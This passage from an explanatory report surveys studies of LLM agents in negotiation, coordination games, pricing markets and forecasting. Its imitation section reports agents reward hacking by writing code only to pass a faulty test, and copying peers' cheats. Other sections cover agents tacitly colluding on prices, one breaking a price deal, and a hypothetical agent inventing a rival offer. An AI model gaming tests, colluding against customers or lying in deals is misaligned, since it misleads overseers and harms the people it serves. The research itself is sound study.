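However, agents may not profit from knowing the other side's position. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their opponents cared about in a negotiation over several issues. The agents understood the information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. They often used it to accommodate the opponent without asking for enough in return. An ordinary model may therefore waste an advantage that a model trained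 for bargaining would use.

### Training an opponent against a fixed model

The most direct way to measure exploitability is to hold one negotiator fixed and train another to beat it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The seller copy stayed fixed while the buyer copy learned by trial and error over 802 products.

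After each negotiation with a possible deal, the buyer's reward was:

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

The buyer's score is its share of the surplus. Ending without a deal scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1. Software stopped the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer could not win by tricking it into selling at a loss.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but these soon became so low that many talks failed. It then raised its opening offers a little and reached more deals. Later it lowered them again, but by then it had become persuasive enough to keep the seller talking, and about 90% of talks still succeeded.

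In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60, and jumped to its limit of $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, which it presented as its maximum, and got the product at that price.

The table shows how buyers performed on products they had not seen in training. Both sides' average shares count failed negotiations as zero. The sellers' shares, and the buyers' shares against Qwen3, are calculated from the published deal rates and scores.

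| Seller | Buyer | Talks ending in a deal | Buyer's average share | Seller's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Untrained Qwen3 | 73% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3 | Trained Qwen3 | 92% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3 | 75% | 41% | 34% |

Training against the fixed seller cut that seller's average share from 56% to 15%, even though more talks ended in a deal. The seller's worst-case share could be even lower, since a longer or better training run might have found more to exploit.

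The buyer had never bargained with GPT-5.4 in training, yet it got about twice as much from a GPT-5.4 seller as a GPT-5.4 buyer did. Its advantage over the GPT-5.4 buyer was about the same when the seller was Qwen3. That suggests it learned to exploit a weakness the two models share, such as giving ground to low opening offers and steady pressure. If so, spreading users across several companies' models would protect them less than it seems. But the GPT-5.4 seller held out more often, and the share of talks that failed rose from 9% to 25%, so the buyer took some of its gain from the seller but also lost more deals.

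A seller can defend itself with a simple instruction. When Liu and colleagues told the Qwen3 seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer's average share fell to about 12%. But a seller that refuses nearly all offers would also lose ordinary customers who could buy elsewhere.

Some models can be exploited even without special training. For each pair of models, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* includes 200 negotiations in which no price could benefit both sides. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 9.5%, while o3 sellers never did.

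The same study also shows that training against a fixed opponent doesn't always work. Small Qwen3 models first learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which raised an 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1 from 22% to 41%. Trial-and-error training against GPT-4.1 then lowered it to 20%. The reward was the likely cause. Accepting a loss earned the same profit score as walking away, and any profitable deal scored higher than no deal, so the model learned to close deals. Liu and colleagues heavily penalised offers above the budget and rewarded little besides surplus, and their buyer learned to hold out for better deals.

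### Training as a defence

Training can teach a negotiator to exploit other agents' habits, so it may also be able to correct a negotiator's own exploitable habits. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* on a weakness close to the first-proposal bias. A seller with one product negotiates separately with three buyers, who can't see one another's negotiations. The seller can send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer. One buyer has a budget at or above the list price, and the other two have budgets below it. All three open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first bids reveal almost nothing about their budgets.

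Untrained models tended to settle on whichever buyer looked best early. In one example, the untrained Qwen3 seller talked to a single buyer and sold for $19, which was 25 cents above its cost. It never contacted another buyer who could have paid $40. After training, the seller first quoted the full list price of $34.99 to each buyer. It then focused on the buyer whose bids kept rising and sold for $32.50.

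| Seller | Talks ending in a sale | Sales made to the richest buyer | Profit per sale, as a share of the gap between cost and list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 36% | 57% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning | 68% | 38% | 18% |
| Trained Qwen3 | 83% | 99.5% | 70% |

Simply talking to more buyers didn't help. GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 2.94 out of three buyers and still usually sold to the wrong one. The trained seller contacted only 2.47 on average, but used its messages to find out who would pay more. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business in Microsoft's marketplace without choosing better. Both results suggest that telling an agent to get more quotes is not enough if it can't compare them well.

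The researchers then changed the test to use five buyers with less predictable budgets and more revealing opening bids. The trained seller again earned the most overall, but its lead over GPT-5.1 shrank. It earned 77% of the gap between cost and list price on each sale, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1, but it made a sale in only 71% of negotiations, compared with 95%. At least 24% of its negotiations therefore ended without a sale that GPT-5.1's results suggest was possible, wasting gains that buyers and sellers could have shared.

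This agent was a seller, whereas the customers' agents in Microsoft's marketplace were buyers, and nobody has yet shown that the same training would teach those agents to wait for better offers. A developer could get part of the benefit without training by having ordinary software collect proposals for a minute and then pass them to the model together.

The three buyers in the main test were frozen copies of the buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained in their earlier experiment. That buyer had taken most of the surplus from a fixed seller. Against these copies, a newly trained seller got prices much closer to the list price than to cost, helped by being able to turn to other buyers. A trained agent can therefore become a target itself if its developer stops updating it. Neither experiment let both sides keep learning, so it remains unknown whether they would settle on an even split or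 keep taking turns exploiting each other.

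## Coordination games between copies of one model

A trained opponent can exploit a model's predictable habits, but predictability can also help agents coordinate. When two agents have to make the same choice without discussing it, each needs to guess what the other will do. Two copies of one model tend to guess alike, which helps them match but makes it harder for them to choose differently when they have to.

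Researchers study coordination games, which reward players either for making the same choice or for making different ones. These games are simpler than bargaining because the players make no offers and usually can't talk, but bargaining agents face both problems. A buyer and a seller need to agree on one price, while ten buyers with ten possible sellers do best if each approaches a different seller.

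### Focal points

Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Similarly, two people who have to meet in Paris without having agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

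*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and language models coordinate their answers. In November 2025, the researchers asked 301 people and 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some could earn a reward by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some could earn one by giving a different answer. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of rules, and the researchers calculated how often two independent answers agreed.

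| Who answers | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish two reasons why agents agree. Primary algorithmic monoculture is the similarity agents show when nothing rewards it. Under that condition, copies of one model agreed 58% of the time. Strategic algorithmic monoculture is the adjustment agents make when similarity is rewarded or penalized. Copies agreed 14 percentage points more often when matching was rewarded and 31 points less often when differing was rewarded.

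When asked for a positive number, the models chose 1 only 6% of the time if matching a partner's answer earned nothing, but 79% of the time if it earned a reward. They seem to have switched from their usual answers to the number a partner would most likely expect.

### Why copies fail to differ

Choosing different options should be easier than choosing the same one. An agent that picks at random from *n* options will differ from its partner (*n* − 1)/*n* of the time, whatever the partner does. When the options are the 12 months, that is 92% of the time. But an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question will never differ from a copy of itself.

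The models' written reasoning showed that they often understood the task and looked for an obscure answer, but two copies can settle on the same one. Every model could list many valid answers. When told to write such a list and pick from it at random, copies gave the same answer only 12% of the time.

Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, helped less. The lowest setting made copies agree more often under all three sets of rules. The highest seemed to make them agree less often, but the difference could be due to chance. Even at the highest setting, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing, so a user can't fix the problem just by raising the temperature.

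Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 points in games that rewarded matching answers and lowered it by 2 points in games that rewarded different answers. Neither change was statistically significant on average, although models that don't reason before answering did get significantly better at giving different answers. Giving each copy the age, job and other characteristics of a different human participant brought the results closer to people's, but people were still much better at giving different answers.

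The results also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, agreed 92–93% of the time under all three sets of rules, so the reward had almost no effect. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 65% of the time without a reward and 11% of the time when they were rewarded for differing.

### Lists, roles and newer models

Models lose some of their advantage at matching answers when they have to choose from a fixed list. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, which pooled answers from several models, the models matched answers about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, some of which had answers that stood out for cultural reasons.

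More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote a long argument and then chose whichever option came first. If many buyers' agents do this with the same list of sellers, they will all contact the first one. A platform could spread them out by shuffling the list for each buyer.

Some newer models are much better at choosing different actions from their copies, at least in two-player games. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave 13 models one-round games and told each player that the other ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the result in an equilibrium where both players choose independently. In the game that rewarded choosing different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Gemini 3.5 Flash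 reached the best possible result in five of the seven types of game.

Two copies choosing at random would score about 0 in the differing game, so Luna's copies must have used some difference between the players, perhaps which side of the payoff table each was on. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent also have different roles, but agents for ten buyers looking for the same product may have no such difference.

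Sinishaw and colleagues ran team games with four to six agents, which come closer to that case. They left out Gemini and Luna because of the cost. Most of the open-weight models scored below 0 in nearly every game when each agent had three options. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports that language-model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

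### What copies might do when they bargain

These experiments did not involve haggling over a price, so any conclusions about bargaining are inferences. Copies might settle quickly on an obvious price or an even split, which would save time and prevent some impasses.

An obvious price isn't always fair. In the bicycle sale, with limits of $40 and $70, both agents might find $50 a natural place to stop. That would give the buyer two thirds of the surplus, even though neither agent bargained better.

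Existing evidence offers only limited support for this idea. Copies of Qwen3-Max split the supply-contract surplus 91 to 9, and the agents that sold used cars split the surplus evenly less often than people did. Players in a matching game gain nothing by holding out, but the two sides in a negotiation want different prices.

Aharon and colleagues tested a game between these extremes. Two players sit at a board with discs of different values, and each privately assigns every disc to itself or the other. A disc's value goes to the player they both assigned it to, but if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human moves, did about as well as a program that gives each disc to the closer player. The model averaged 28.5 points and the human player 32.0. Distance may therefore have been an obvious way to divide the discs, though the experiment didn't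 pit two copies of the model against each other.

Copies are also likely to clash over scarce sellers or time slots. Suppose ten buyers each choose one of ten equally good sellers, and each seller has one item. If all ten buyers make the same choice, they reach only one seller. If they choose at random, the chance that all ten miss a particular seller is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so on average they reach 10 × (1 − 0.35) = 6.5 different sellers.

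Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. The table uses the agreement rates from Ballestero and colleagues' experiment for this market. It assumes that all buyers have the same favourite seller, and that a buyer that doesn't choose the favourite is equally likely to choose any of the other nine.

| How the buyers choose | Chance that two buyers pick the same seller | Sellers reached on average |
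|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns them | 0% | 10 |
| At random | 10% | 6.5 |
| As copies that try to differ | 27% | 5.0 |
| As copies with no reason to differ | 58% | 3.2 |
| Identically | 100% | 1 |

If every deal creates $30 of surplus, buyers who choose sellers at random create $195 of the possible $300 on average, while buyers who all choose the same seller create $30. Buyers who fail can usually try again, so much of the surplus is delayed rather than lost. After two attempts, buyers who keep choosing at random among the remaining sellers will have made about nine deals, compared with two for buyers who all work through the same list in the same order.

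These clashes are fairly easy to prevent if someone anticipates them. A developer could have ordinary software pick at random among sellers the model rates equally good, and a marketplace could show which time slots other buyers have already requested. Users' different locations and tastes would also spread their agents across sellers. The risk is greatest for standard goods, because buyers have little reason to prefer different sellers.

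### When sellers match on a high price

In collusion, matching benefits the players but harms outsiders. If sellers all keep their prices high, they earn more and their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers don't communicate.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market that shows why a high price is hard to sustain. Four sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1.00 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.08 per period, and none could earn more that period by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price of 2.05, which maximises their combined profit, each earns 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. The high price lasts only if the sellers refrain from undercutting, for example because they expect the others to retaliate.

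In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether two GPT-4 agents would collude on prices. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 periods, and after each period it saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being an AI. They could communicate only through their prices.

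In this two-firm market, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. When the instructions included a note that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69 by the end. When they only repeated the goal of long-run profit, prices were even higher and total profits were close to the monopoly level. This small change in wording, which didn't mention cooperation between rivals, made customers noticeably worse off.

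The effect seen with GPT-4 appeared again in February 2026, when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the higher prices. Prices averaged 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level. Profits rose about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The agents' notes about avoiding price wars explain part of this. Fish and colleagues reset some GPT-4 runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about the same amount.

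Agents bidding for buyers can also hold prices down at the seller's expense. In repeated auctions, two GPT-4 agents bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, the two bidders together kept about 23% of the item's value, which would have gone to the seller under competitive bidding. They kept about 1% when the instructions instead stressed that higher bids win more often.

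### Whether collusion needs a shared model

Fish and colleagues' main experiments used the same model for both firms, so they can't show how much the shared model contributed. Lee compared same-model markets with mixed ones, using cheap models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table shows six of the 11 combinations. The monopoly gain is the extra profit sellers would earn by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive price.

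| Sellers | Average price | Share of monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

In every run, copies of the same model opened at exactly the same price, 3.00 for Gemini and 2.50 for Claude. The price then fell in most Gemini markets but stayed at 3.00 in four of the 20. Matching on this obvious price hurt every seller in those four markets, because it was so far above the monopoly price that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents nevertheless described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

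The GPT markets also hurt customers without benefiting sellers. Prices drifted above the monopoly level, apparently because each agent followed the others' prices without calculating what would be profitable. These markets would have looked competitive from their low profits alone, even though their average price was the highest of any combination.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average, compared with 40% for same-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model came close to the competitive price, but its difference from the same-model average is no longer statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. Which models are in a market seems to matter more than how many different ones there are.

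In mixed markets, the agents that kept prices high didn't earn the most. Gemini tended to hold the highest price among the three models whose markets usually settled, while DeepSeek and Claude priced slightly below it and sold more. A firm that wants to profit from high prices would therefore prefer its rivals to run Gemini.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in goals and information can break collusion even when the model is the same. In tests with versions of DeepSeek-R1, two sellers that both aimed for long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It barely changed, to 21%, when one seller used a larger model than the other.

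Prices also depended on the number of sellers, though not linearly. When all sellers aimed for long-run profit, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Results from two-firm markets may therefore exaggerate the danger in markets with many sellers.

How a company connects the model to its pricing system can also decide the outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied firms selling an identical product, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When all the agents saw the full history of prices and chose one price each period, they could keep prices high. When they all instead saw a summary of their own profits and, every 25 or 50 periods, gave a range of possible prices with a probability for each, they moved towards the competitive price.

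Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law. Fish and colleagues use it more broadly, for any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the distinction matters because prices in the GPT markets were high even though the agents showed little sign of coordinating.

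Some evidence comes from real markets, though it doesn't involve language models. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. That fits the idea that similar software on both sides raises prices, but it doesn't show whether both stations had to use the same program for margins to rise.

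All these simulated sellers posted prices and met the same rivals hundreds of times. Haggling, by contrast, usually ends in a private price, so a seller's agent may not know when a rival has undercut it. Keppo and colleagues' results with unequal data suggest this should make collusion harder. A platform that showed sellers' agents the prices of one another's completed deals would remove this obstacle.

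Agents that can talk might be able to collude more directly, but might not keep their promises. In a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, three different models ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

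### Imitation

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating spread this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks were programming problems, so the experiments don't show whether agents would also copy bargaining tactics.

Each coding problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, against its instructions. In one experiment, teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

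Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat acts as permission, while the code shows other agents a method that works.

Vaid then placed Luna agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw six neighbours' latest code but not whether it had passed. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents sent warnings, this kept the final share down to 12%.

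The effect did not extend to Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In smaller experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on a new problem within the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

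If bargaining agents imitate one another in the same way, they are most likely to do so inside a company whose agents share a record of past deals. For example, a purchasing agent might get a lower price by inventing a rival offer, and the system might record the deal as a success. Other agents could then copy the lie, even if they had different instructions or ran on different models. Agents representing strangers would have less opportunity to copy one another because they seldom see each other's negotiations.

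## Simulated freight, forecasting and financial markets with shared errors

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without seeing one another's work. Suppose ten agents each estimate what a used car is worth, and each estimate is typically off by $1,000. If their errors are independent, the high and low estimates partly cancel out, and the average is typically off by about $316. If all ten make the same error, the average is still off by $1,000.

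### How many independent agents a crowd is worth

Most groups fall between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics converts a group of *n* agents into the number of independent agents that would be equally accurate on average:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance *σ*², the average of *n* agents has variance

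*rσ*² + (1 − *r*)*σ*²/*n*

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table applies this to the used car.

| Correlation of errors | Ten agents count as | A million agents count as | Typical error of a million agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 | $1 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 | $316 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | $632 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.47 | $825 |

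The formula leaves out any constant bias, such as overvaluing every car by $500, which averaging can't remove.

### Ten forecasters that count as 1.4

The 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price of each answer serves as the group's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The researchers gave ten agents $100 each to bet on 50 two-answer questions from a test of common misconceptions. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024.

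The researchers also ran four small models separately and compared their errors. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For runs of two different models, the correlation was 0.40, so ten forecasters on ten different models would count as about 2.2 independent forecasters.

The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Begin and colleagues conclude that the market does worse than one agent, but the margins of error overlap, and two other sets of trials with ten agents gave 68.0% and 70.4%. It's safer to conclude that extra agents didn't help. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% with five to 40 agents.

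Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better-rated one. They found that the correlation in Tülu 3 models rose after this step, from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. They argue that the training steers every copy towards the same preferred answers.

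The training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so skipping it would be a poor remedy. Varying the instructions looks more promising. When the researchers gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as between different models, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Questions about misconceptions probably exaggerate the problem, because they target errors that are common in the text models learn from. People would also share some of these errors, and the study doesn't compare the agents with a human crowd.

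### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

Agents can also cause trouble when they make the same sensible choice and only a few of them can get what they want. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, July 2026) simulated a freight market in which agents for 50 shippers chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The study used three small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

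Each agent saw the carriers' prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and ranked its top three. The load went to the first with enough room. A formula set prices without any haggling by the agents, raising a carrier's price after a day when demand exceeded its capacity and lowering it after a slow day.

In runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the most popular carrier received 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, though no carrier had room for more than about four average loads. The researchers tested all three models on one set of carriers, and all three had the same favourite, the cheapest of the highly reliable companies.

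Three parts of the market could then ease or prolong the pile-up:

- **Capacity** spread the loads. When the favourite was full, shippers moved to their second and third choices, which gave work to carriers that few had picked first.
- **Prices** set the pace. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share.
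- **Ratings** could have locked newcomers out, since a carrier without customers gets no reviews. But the overflow gave newcomers a chance. One excellent carrier started with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews, served 81 loads and finished at 0.84.

Freezing the ratings, or replacing them with each carrier's true reliability, had no detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. But unreliable carriers in the simulation delivered just as well as reliable ones, so this doesn't show that good ratings are useless.

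The market corrected itself only partly, and at shippers' expense. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to about 42% at the end, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. In some runs, it still ended above 60%. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight, and the shippers' surplus halved.

Ezaki and colleagues then tested changes a platform could make. When the platform showed how much room each carrier had left that day, the top three's final share fell from 46% to 29% and the shippers' surplus doubled. Total surplus also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, because fewer loads went undelivered. Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models lowered the top three's share only to 41%. With just five runs, that drop could be due to chance or could reflect a modest benefit.

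With GPT-5.4 mini, shorter lists also reduced the top three carriers' share. It was 26–31% when each agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer carriers, and 43% when it saw all 20. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent can't choose a carrier that isn't on its list. In markets run entirely on Claude, the share stayed at 25–31% whatever the length of the list.

Real companies' agents would probably crowd together less. All 50 simulated shippers used the same prompt apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first day's crowding as an upper limit.

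### When traders believe the same false report

In the freight market, crowding raised prices and drove some customers away. Whether traders' shared behaviour steadies or disrupts a financial market depends on the information they share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study from September 2026, split each agent's trade into two parts:

trade = *λ* × (true value − price) + everything else

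The first part pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and *λ* measures how hard the agent pushes. The second part includes reactions to trends, news and the agent's own holdings. These reactions average out if they are independent across agents, but if they have correlation *r*, part of their variance remains however many agents trade, as with the car estimates.

The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They estimated that even with an unlimited number of models, about half of a single model's variance would remain (0.010 out of 0.021). Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but sharing a developer made no detectable difference. This pairwise evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models.

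In the second experiment, copies of one model traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with AI agents, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they all had roughly accurate information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left a larger pricing error than the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, but only because it traded more cautiously.

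The third experiment added false information. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and advising it to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would sell when it should have bought. With only AI agents trading, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the comments were neutral, all three models' orders always moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, Sonnet's orders did so 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5's 54% and Gemini's 68%.

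More capable agents therefore made the market less stable only when everyone received the same false report, and even then the evidence that capability was the cause is indirect. The first experiment links capability to similarity, and the third shows what happens when similar agents are misled. Neither experiment varied capability alone, and the third compared only three models. The third also tested gullibility as much as similarity, since a single agent that believed the comments would have made the same mistake. A mix of models would have helped little if they all believed the comments.

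Mixing models can even cause instability. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents repeatedly forecast an asset's price, and the price followed their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. Higher forecasts raise the price, which can lead to still higher forecasts. The researchers tested 15 models. Some single-model markets settled near 60, while others produced bubbles in which the price exceeded 300. Mixed markets could either stabilize or form bubbles from the same starting conditions, and some had bubbles even though only a minority of agents ran on bubble-prone models. Some advanced models began following the trend once others did, which could earn them more but also make prices swing further.

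### A better shared tool can make everyone worse off

Shared algorithms can do harm even when nobody spreads false information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with either its own reviewer or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

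An invented example shows how the better tool can produce worse results. Two buyers each need one of three sellers. Two sellers are sound and worth $100 to a buyer, and the third is worth nothing. A buyer's private review ranks the bad seller first 20% of the time, second 20% and last 60%. A shared tool never ranks it first, but ranks it second 48% of the time and last 52%.

| Your method | Your average gain if the other buyer uses a private review | Your average gain if the other buyer uses the shared tool |
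|---|---|---|
| Private review | $78.00 | $75.00 |
| Shared tool | $90.40 | $76.00 |

Each buyer does better with the shared tool whatever the other buyer does, so both use it and get $76, even though both would get $78 with private reviews. When both use the tool, the second buyer has to take the second seller on the list, which is the bad one 48% of the time. With a separate review, the second buyer gets a fresh opinion on the remaining sellers.

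Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though they would hire better people without it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If the algorithm is accurate enough, however, everyone gains from sharing it.

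The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. With one standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that choose their own tools achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

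Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against some criticisms, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate reviewers also share biases, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less independent judgement than the theory assumes. A single algorithm could also combine the information that separate ones would use. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose the best candidates. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They are unsure whether anyone could build the combined algorithm in practice, because it might require collecting all the separate data.

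Outside simulations, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications from 3 million people. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), 10% of those who applied for four positions were rejected for all four, well above the rate expected if the decisions were independent. The employers used 42 different models from one vendor, so employers that buy from the same vendor may make similar decisions even if they use different models.

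### What carries over to bargaining

A prediction market combines many opinions into one price, but a negotiation between two agents has no such averaging, so an agent that overpays by $500 costs its user $500 whether or not a million other agents do the same. The effective number of independent agents matters for the total result across a population, and for anyone who relies on several agents to catch one another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five fraud-detection agents built on one model. All five miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the fraud look legitimate. If a company has a second copy of its negotiator check each contract, and the two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.68, the company would have the equivalent of only 1.2 independent readers.

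Errors are probably less correlated across separate deals than in the forecasting test, where every agent answered the same questions. Two negotiations usually involve different goods, limits and opponents. Copies of a model will still make the same mistake when their deals share something the model gets wrong, such as a standard warranty clause. A constant bias, like Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller in the supply-contract experiment, affects every deal whatever its details.

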